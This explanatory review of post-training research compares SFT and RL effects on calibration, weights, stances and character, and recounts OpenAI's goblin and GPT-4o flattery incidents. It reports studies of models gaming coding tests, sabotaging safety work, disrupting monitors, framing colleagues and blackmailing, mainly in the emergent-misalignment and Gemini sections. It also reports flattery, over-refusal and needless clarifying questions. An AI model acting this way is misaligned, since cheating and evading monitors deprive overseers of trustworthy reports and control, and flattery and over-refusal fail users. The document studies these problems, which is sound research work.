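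Olmo 3's DPO stage removed 23% of the variety in one version. That is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the preferred answers could have differed from the rejected ones in many other ways. Raters also don't necessarily prefer familiar text. Sui scored story continuations with a reward model trained on experts' preferences, and the more surprising ones scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 to 0.11.

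### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The confidence may be implied by the probability the model gives its answer, or the model may state it in words. To measure calibration, researchers often sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

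$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right has an error of 30 points.

Pretraining encourages a model's implied confidence to be calibrated. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the correct answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always says A. This raises its accuracy from 52% to 60%, but also raises its implied confidence to 100%.

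OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this among the evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence after instruction tuning as well, so the damage isn't specific to RL.

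Reward models can make overconfidence worse. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are right, and RL then trains the policy to sound confident. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer labelled as their own than in the same answer from a user. This resembles the self-delusion described earlier, though the label may simply prompt the model to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

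Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way most tests are graded. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects $p-\lambda(1-p)$ points from answering, which is positive only if

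$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a cost of 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence.

Developers can also reward the confidence estimate itself. If a model states confidence $c$ and loses $(1-c)^2$ points when right and $c^2$ when wrong, its expected loss is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right ($c=p$). RLCR (Damani and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for calibration with one for accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model estimate its chance of being right before it starts to reason and again later. The first estimate is rewarded using the results of a whole group of responses, and the second using the individual response. After 500 steps of this RL, a 7-billion-parameter model had the best trade-off among the methods tested, and a 30-billion-parameter model was among those with the lowest calibration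 error.

These methods, like ordinary RL, train the model on its own text, so they are good evidence that the reward, rather than the source of the text, determines whether RL makes a model overconfident.

Recent models still need such corrections. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, *BAS* (2026) found calibration errors typically between 60% and 90%. Adjusting the stated confidence to match accuracy on a separate set of questions reduced the errors to single digits. But low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence helps people decide which answers to trust. A model that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

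### Does RL change only a few weights?

Researchers can also compare the weights of two versions of a model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. They counted DPO and similar methods as RL. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after thousands of training steps.

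The changed weights were spread almost evenly through the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen, they got nearly identical models. They suggest that RL changes so little because it trains on text close to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

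Shenfeld and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the sparsity. Most training software stores weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small updates can be rounded away. When they repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. The small number of changed weights therefore can't be why RL preserves old abilities.

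Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain how rounding can erase small updates. A bfloat16 weight changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical RL learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step, about 1/26 of the change needed. Training software often keeps a float32 copy of the weights in which small steps add up, so the bfloat16 weight changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

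In their runs, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The share of unchanged values remained above 98.5% when the model wrote new training text only once every 32 steps, so the effect does not require new text at every step.

Piskorz and colleagues also counted unchanged weights in their distillation experiments, and the learning rate affected the count far more than whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Training left 85% to 90% of weights unchanged at the lower learning rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own text. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test the effect of the learning rate, so it could account for part of the contrast they found between familiar and unfamiliar text.

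Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but don't think it explains everything. With a stricter count, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate largely removed the effect, but there was still a pattern to which weights changed. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

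Rounding may also explain some of this overlap, since a smaller update is enough to change a small weight, and the same weights were small at the start of all five runs. Zhu and colleagues also found that RL left the strongest directions of the weight matrices more intact than SFT did. This suggests a real difference between the finished models, but it may come from learning rate or data, which usually also differ between released RL and SFT models.

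### Changes in internal representations

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how a model processes text, because a small change in many weights can matter more than a large change in a few. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the network's activations, the values its layers compute for a given input, on Wikipedia paragraphs. The activations changed much less after RL than after SFT.

They also tested whether changes in activations could predict forgetting in the toy task with clothing and digits. The fit was only moderate ($R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.55, against 0.96 for KL divergence), and RL and SFT followed different curves, so the same amount of internal change could go with different amounts of forgetting. The size of a change in activations also doesn't show which abilities it affects. Li and colleagues used probes that test for a specific kind of information, but they examined only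 one pair of models, whose post-training included both SFT and RL.

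## Tests of which stage sets character and safety behaviour

A model's character is how it tends to respond when a request involves honesty, harm or contested values. Developers shape it in both SFT and RL. To find out which stage is responsible for a trait, some researchers compare the model after SFT with the finished model. Others change only the SFT text or the RL reward.

### Gemini without its later training

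In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published an informal test of the first kind. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and ran only SFT on them, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through RL. The comparison covered four areas:

- Dilemmas about alignment, each in a single prompt. A judge model decided how often the response made the wrong choice, and how often the model seemed aware of being in a test.
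- Refusals. The team measured how often a model refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- Cheating on a coding task. The model had to make an algorithm faster, as measured by a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit.
- Ordinary use. Judge models searched for unwanted behaviour in the reasoning and responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

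The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly in all four areas, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. It did not extend this conclusion to other companies' models and warned that future versions of Gemini might differ.

The test can't separate pretraining from SFT, because every model in it had both, and it doesn't rule out an indirect role for RL. In a follow-up, the team traced some of Gemini's traits to the teacher model that wrote SFT answers. If RL shaped that teacher, RL's effects could reach a new model through SFT. The same problem arose with flattery in open models. So the test shows that the final round of RL wasn't needed to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour might still depend on earlier RL, such as any used to train the teacher.

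Two models can also have similar averages but behave differently. Each might cheat on 10% of tasks, for example, but on entirely different ones. Rare behaviour is even harder to compare, and the team notes that many of the cases its judges flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of the 50,000 responses, or 500. If RL raised the number of real cases from 5 to 25, the total flagged would rise from about 505 to 525. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large, so the fivefold increase in real cases would go unnoticed.

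### Stances traced through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested checkpoints throughout training, which shows when a change happens as well as whether it does. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The test was a set of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. A model's value on topic $T$ is the average of these probabilities:

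$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big],\qquad s\in\{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

where $x$ is a question on the topic and $y$ the model's answer. A drift is the change in $v$ between two checkpoints. If the probability of a neutral answer goes from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift is 0.38.

When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, most of the drift in its answers on immigration happened in the first 9% of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. Although neither dataset was designed to teach opinions, the training text explains the contrast well, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

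Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two widely used preference datasets. They describe the resulting drifts as minimal. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
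| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The description "minimal" fits DPO on this measure, but SimPO's drifts on immigration and climate change are larger than the 0.15 drift from SFT on Alpaca. The figures support the narrower claim that preference training usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

The drifts are small partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections take similar stances and differ mostly in style and length. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They always labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and as rejected in the other.

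DPO now had a strong effect. When the preferred responses supported immigration, the smaller Llama model's drift towards support was 0.53 under DPO, compared with 0.15 under SimPO. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, a stance the model rarely expressed after SFT, DPO moved it only part of the way towards opposition. PPO barely changed the model in either case, with support drifting by 0.00 and −0.02.

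PPO may have had so little effect because it used a KL penalty, since weakening the penalty allowed larger drifts. PPO was also the only one of the three methods that trained on text the model had freshly generated. This may have contributed, because a reward can't strengthen a stance that the model almost never takes. Separating these explanations would require PPO and DPO runs that stay equally close to the starting model.

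### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's follow-up reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT alone:

- Negative emotion. Testers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the intensity of its reaction from 0 to 10.
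- Date confusion. The model summarised documents dated 2026, and a judge counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026. There were 800 such prompts.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity to threaten someone.

The team considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering:

1. Mild examples of the trait get past the filter, and the model generalises from them.
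2. Subliminal learning occurs, in which text passes on a trait of the model that wrote it even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. This happens when the two models started from the same initial parameters.
3. The pretrained model has already read about Gemini, and SFT examples that identify it as Gemini bring out the character it read about.
4. The remaining examples still fit a character who would have the trait.
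5. The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Some prompts encourage the trait regardless of how the examples answer them.
7. Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

The third and fourth explanations rely on the persona selection model, the idea that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that post-training selects one consistent with the examples.

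To narrow the possible explanations, the team used the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only the answers. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with the other models' answers. This counts against explaining these two traits by the prompts or by pretraining alone. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial parameters.

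Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the answers. The three traits are therefore unlikely to belong to a single "Gemini character" that a model acquires all at once.

The team then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. In 734 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's original answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion after SFT |
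|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that the student learns this readiness from the teacher. Blackmail was also easier to bring back. It increased when the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, on which either model had refused a request.

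Replacing an answer probably works better than deleting it because the replacement shows the model what to do instead. After deletion, the model has no example of how to treat a date in 2026, so it generalises from related behaviour in the remaining Gemini answers. The team can't yet tell whether it generalises from mild examples of that behaviour or from an overall impression of the character who wrote them.

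These runs used the same base model, prompts and loss, so they are unusually direct evidence that it matters who writes the SFT text. However, they compare only outside authors, so they don't test the student's own text. Olmo's low blackmail score may also reflect limited ability as much as good character, because it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail.

### Teaching chosen traits

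The same Google DeepMind team also tried to add traits, starting from a short list of positive ones. It generated synthetic documents describing Gemini as having these traits, for use in midtraining, and synthetic conversations in which the assistant demonstrated them. A model drafted each response in the conversations, then critiqued and rewrote it, much as in the SFT stage of Constitutional AI.

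The training conversations were short exchanges in which users asked for difficult advice, and the tests were deliberately different. In one, a user with growing delusions spent many turns pressing the model to agree. Others gave the model tools and a task where ethics conflicted with performance, or had an automated auditor apply increasing pressure over five turns. SFT on the conversations instilled the traits robustly enough to carry over to these situations.

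The documents were harder to use. They were much more effective than SFT alone at teaching the model to list the traits, but early versions of the model didn't reliably show them in conversation, so learning a description of good character was not enough to produce the behaviour. Midtraining also often damaged other abilities, and the team spent many weeks without a positive result.

SFT also had side effects. The team tried to teach "appropriate agency" by writing examples in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking users to clarify everything, even "What is 1+1?"

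Filtering also did little to remove such habits here. The team deleted every synthetic example that opened by directly agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise, a pattern found in more than 20% of the data. The trained model still opened that way 41% of the time, down from 52%. Deleting examples that began with emotional reassurance reduced that habit from 26% to 20%. Neither filter noticeably changed how often the model confirmed a user's delusions.

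### Rewarding good behaviour

Two sets of experiments show that RL can change character as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. The researchers trained one model with RL on 95% standard data and 5% trait conversations, and a baseline model on standard data alone with the same amount of compute.

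The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, but with a smaller average gain of 3.6 points.

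A control run used the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the conversations. The table compares both runs with the baseline on ten representative tests.

| Conversations in the added 5% | What the reward favoured | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Trait conversations | Beneficial traits | 7 of 10 |
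| The same conversations | General helpfulness | 0 of 10 |

The model learned from its own responses in both runs, so the gain came from the reward rather than from learning from its own text.

The effect also spread beyond the subject of the training. In another run, where the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a test of avoiding cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and from 0.595 to 0.663 on a test of avoiding deception in written reasoning.

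Part of the gain came from refusing more often. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model had refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

More surprisingly, this model also gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 4.7 on a test of graduate-level science, though the trait conversations weren't designed to teach either. The published error bars cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so the trait run may have gone better overall than the baseline run by chance. The control run's null result makes it less likely that chance explains all of the gains.

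Samyani and Jozdien (December 2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* with open models and their own data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 responses in all. They reproduced the main results. The model showed the traits in fields left out of training, improved on alignment tests and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

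The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation would make the method less useful, since developers would most want to apply it to their newest models.

### When a model learns to cheat

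RL can also make character worse. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning the reward by cheating, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. Emergent misalignment means harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of bad training to unrelated situations.

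Anthropic told a model about possible cheats, either through synthetic documents in earlier training or in the prompt. It then trained the model with RL on coding tasks from its production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that at about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

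Anthropic found that three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during RL that cheating is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation, the model still learns to cheat and still trains on its own text, but the cheating no longer goes against its instructions. The success of inoculation suggests that the spread of misbehaviour depends on what the cheating implies about the model's character, not only on the cheating itself.

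Anthropic's models and training tasks aren't public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems that allowed three cheats. In the prompted version, the system prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats, and the RL prompts didn't mention the cheats.

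All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version under most settings, but only the Olmo models did in the document version. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses after RL on four of the six tests, along with the average over all six. Rates on the other two tests were close to zero. The general questions come from earlier work on emergent misalignment.

| Model and version | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six |
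|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

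Average scores can hide differences in how models behave. The models in the first two rows have almost the same average, but GPT-OSS 20B mostly disrupted the monitor while Olmo 7B mostly framed the colleague.

Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the cheats disabled. In the document version, the larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned when it could cheat. The evidence for the smaller Olmo model was less clear because its behaviour worsened slightly even without cheating. When they combined the documents with the prompts, three models became significantly more misaligned than before, and GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. They conclude that cheating was consistent but wider misbehaviour was not.

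RL didn't cause all of the misbehaviour. Training on documents about cheating made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before RL began, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect. Ordinary next-token training on such documents can therefore change some models' character.

Another result from OpenAI's models has not carried over to Olmo 3. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, in which a model comes to prioritise pleasing its grader over doing the task. The test uses synthetic documents to teach checkpoints from different points in RL what the grader likes and what another authority likes, then measures which one the model tries to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the test to Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect.

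### Does RL change only what the reward bears on?

One way to reconcile these results is that SFT sets a character, which RL then leaves alone unless the reward bears on it. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives this idea a precise meaning. Let $T$ be the set of responses to a prompt that show some trait. Adding up the formula over those responses gives

$$\pi_\beta(T)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y\in T\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

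The trait becomes more common only if responses that show it score higher, on this weighted average, than responses in general. If a model hedges in 20% of its answers, and hedged and plain answers have the same distribution of scores, the share stays at 20%. If plain answers score one point higher and $\beta=0.5$, hedging falls to 3%. With a much stronger penalty of $\beta=5$, it falls only to 17%.

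Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more or less common.

Several findings fit the formula. Ordinary preference data contains little information about political stances, and training on it usually changed them less than SFT did. In OpenAI's experiment, the trait conversations changed the model's behaviour only when the reward favoured the traits. The PPO runs in *Value Drifts* show that a relevant reward isn't always enough to produce a change. This is also consistent with the formula, because a strong penalty or a very rare stance limits how much the model can change.

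The Gemini result is compatible with the idea but doesn't test it, because the team did not describe the rewards used in Gemini's later training. If those rewards had little to do with the measured traits, the formula predicts similar scores. If Google heavily rewarded safe behaviour, the scores might be similar because SFT had already taught nearly all of the rewarded behaviour.

The idea fails if "bears on" means directly rewarding the behaviour. OpenAI's health conversations did not reward honest coding, yet cheating on coding tasks fell. Anthropic's coding tasks did not reward sabotaging safety work. In the stage-by-stage tests of flattery, Olmo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after RL with verifiable rewards, although that training was not designed to reward agreement. The formula can't predict such effects because it applies to each training prompt separately.

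The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that RL changes a trait when the reward favours that trait or something linked to it in the model. Inoculation prompting supports this claim, since it seems to work by weakening the link. But the weaker claim predicts much less, because nobody can yet tell in advance what is linked in a given model. Health advice and honest coding turned out to be linked in OpenAI's model, while cheating and wider misbehaviour were linked in some open models but not others.

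RL may also entrench a character that a little SFT has brought out only shallowly, as Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest. They fine-tuned their trait-trained model and a version from before RL to give bad medical advice. On a general misalignment test scored from 0 to 1, the pre-RL version's score fell by 0.36 and the trait-trained model's by 0.08. They did not fine-tune the standard RL baseline in the same way, so the resistance could come from RL in general rather than from the rewarded traits. Google DeepMind compared the behaviour of the SFT-only and production versions of Gemini but did not fine-tune either towards harm, so those two versions could also differ in how well they resist such fine-tuning.

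## Two incidents in deployed models: flattery and recurring creature words

In most of the experiments on character, researchers picked a trait or a reward to study. OpenAI has also published accounts of two habits it trained into ChatGPT by accident. One was mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. The other was flattery, which became so strong after an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew the update within days.

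### A reward for playfulness

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its output for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

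OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards. The company did not find the numbers alarming at the time. Raw counts can also mislead, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends comparing them with counts from prose written for a similar purpose. When OpenAI later looked for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

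A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its prompt described the model as a playful mentor and told it to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

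The prompt accounts for some of this, since it calls for playfulness. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

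Because the comparison is between responses to the same task, differences between tasks can't explain why responses that mention goblins scored higher. The word itself may not have raised the score, since those responses may also have been more playful throughout. This makes little difference to training, because RL reinforces every word of a high-scoring response.

OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but the formula for the best model under a KL penalty suggests that a modest difference could be enough. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and such responses score 0.3 points higher than the others. The best model would then mention a goblin in about 2% of its responses with $\beta=0.1$, and in about 29% with $\beta=0.05$.

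### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked creature words during training with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A tenfold rise, for example, could take the rate from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, so the habit could spread to ordinary responses and still look concentrated in the Nerdy personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

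The parallel rise is good evidence for this, but another reward in the same run could also have favoured creature words. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for transfer in small open models. They generated answers that all mentioned goblins and used them for SFT under different system prompts, one of which was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

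| SFT on goblin answers | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the first row, the "training prompt" is the persona prompt used in the other two rows. A habit taught only under a persona prompt hardly appeared under other prompts. If the model already had the habit in general use, more training under a persona prompt strengthened it everywhere, raising it from 46.4% to 68.0% under other prompts. OpenAI says ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may have started before it first noticed them, so the Nerdy reward could have amplified an existing habit.

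The experiment used SFT, though, and RL may behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems that it could cheat on, it learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer. It cheated about as often under three other prompts, including one that explicitly told it not to. But an expert programmer is much closer to the model's usual role than a nerdy mentor is, and the study found that habits spread further when the training prompt was closer to the default. Transfer through RL is therefore a plausible explanation for the goblins, but the experiments don't show whether it was enough by itself.

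OpenAI also describes a second route, in which the output of one round of training becomes the input of another:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a creature word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Some of these rollouts go into the data for SFT.
5. SFT makes the model more likely to use the word.

DeepSeek deliberately reused model outputs when it built R1, filtering them for correctness and readability. A correct, readable answer that mentioned a goblin would pass both filters. A reused response is off-policy text for the later model, which learns to copy all of it without using the response's original score.

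Copying alone wouldn't make the habit grow, since SFT only trains the model to mention goblins as often as its examples do. For the share of responses with goblins to rise from round to round, something has to make them more likely than others to enter the next dataset. If they were twice as likely, a share of 1% would become 2% after one round, 3.9% after two and 7.5% after three. A reward or a quality filter could have this effect, and so could using responses written with the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't explain how it selected the rollouts.

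The loop is OpenAI's main explanation for why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its SFT data turned up many examples containing the two words, so inherited text is a likely source. But OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or whether the Nerdy reward was still active in GPT-5.5's own RL. If it was, the reward could also have kept the mentions frequent.

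### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering may not fully solve the problem, since Google DeepMind found that deleting the examples of a trait often left the trait in place in Gemini.

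These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that the model receives in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the ban appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it.

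An instruction like this leaves the trained habit in the model's parameters and may not fully suppress it. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. When instructed in a prompt to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

They also tried to contain habits during training by penalising any change in how the model responds without a system prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins in 56.0% of answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and in 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, it mentioned them in 61.0% and 4.5%. Mixing in the original model's own responses worked equally well. A developer doesn't need to know in advance which habit will appear, which would have been useful here because the designers of the Nerdy reward didn't anticipate the goblins.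 The developer does need to know which behaviour should stay the same, and so far the evidence comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattery incident happened a year earlier and was much shorter. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

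OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

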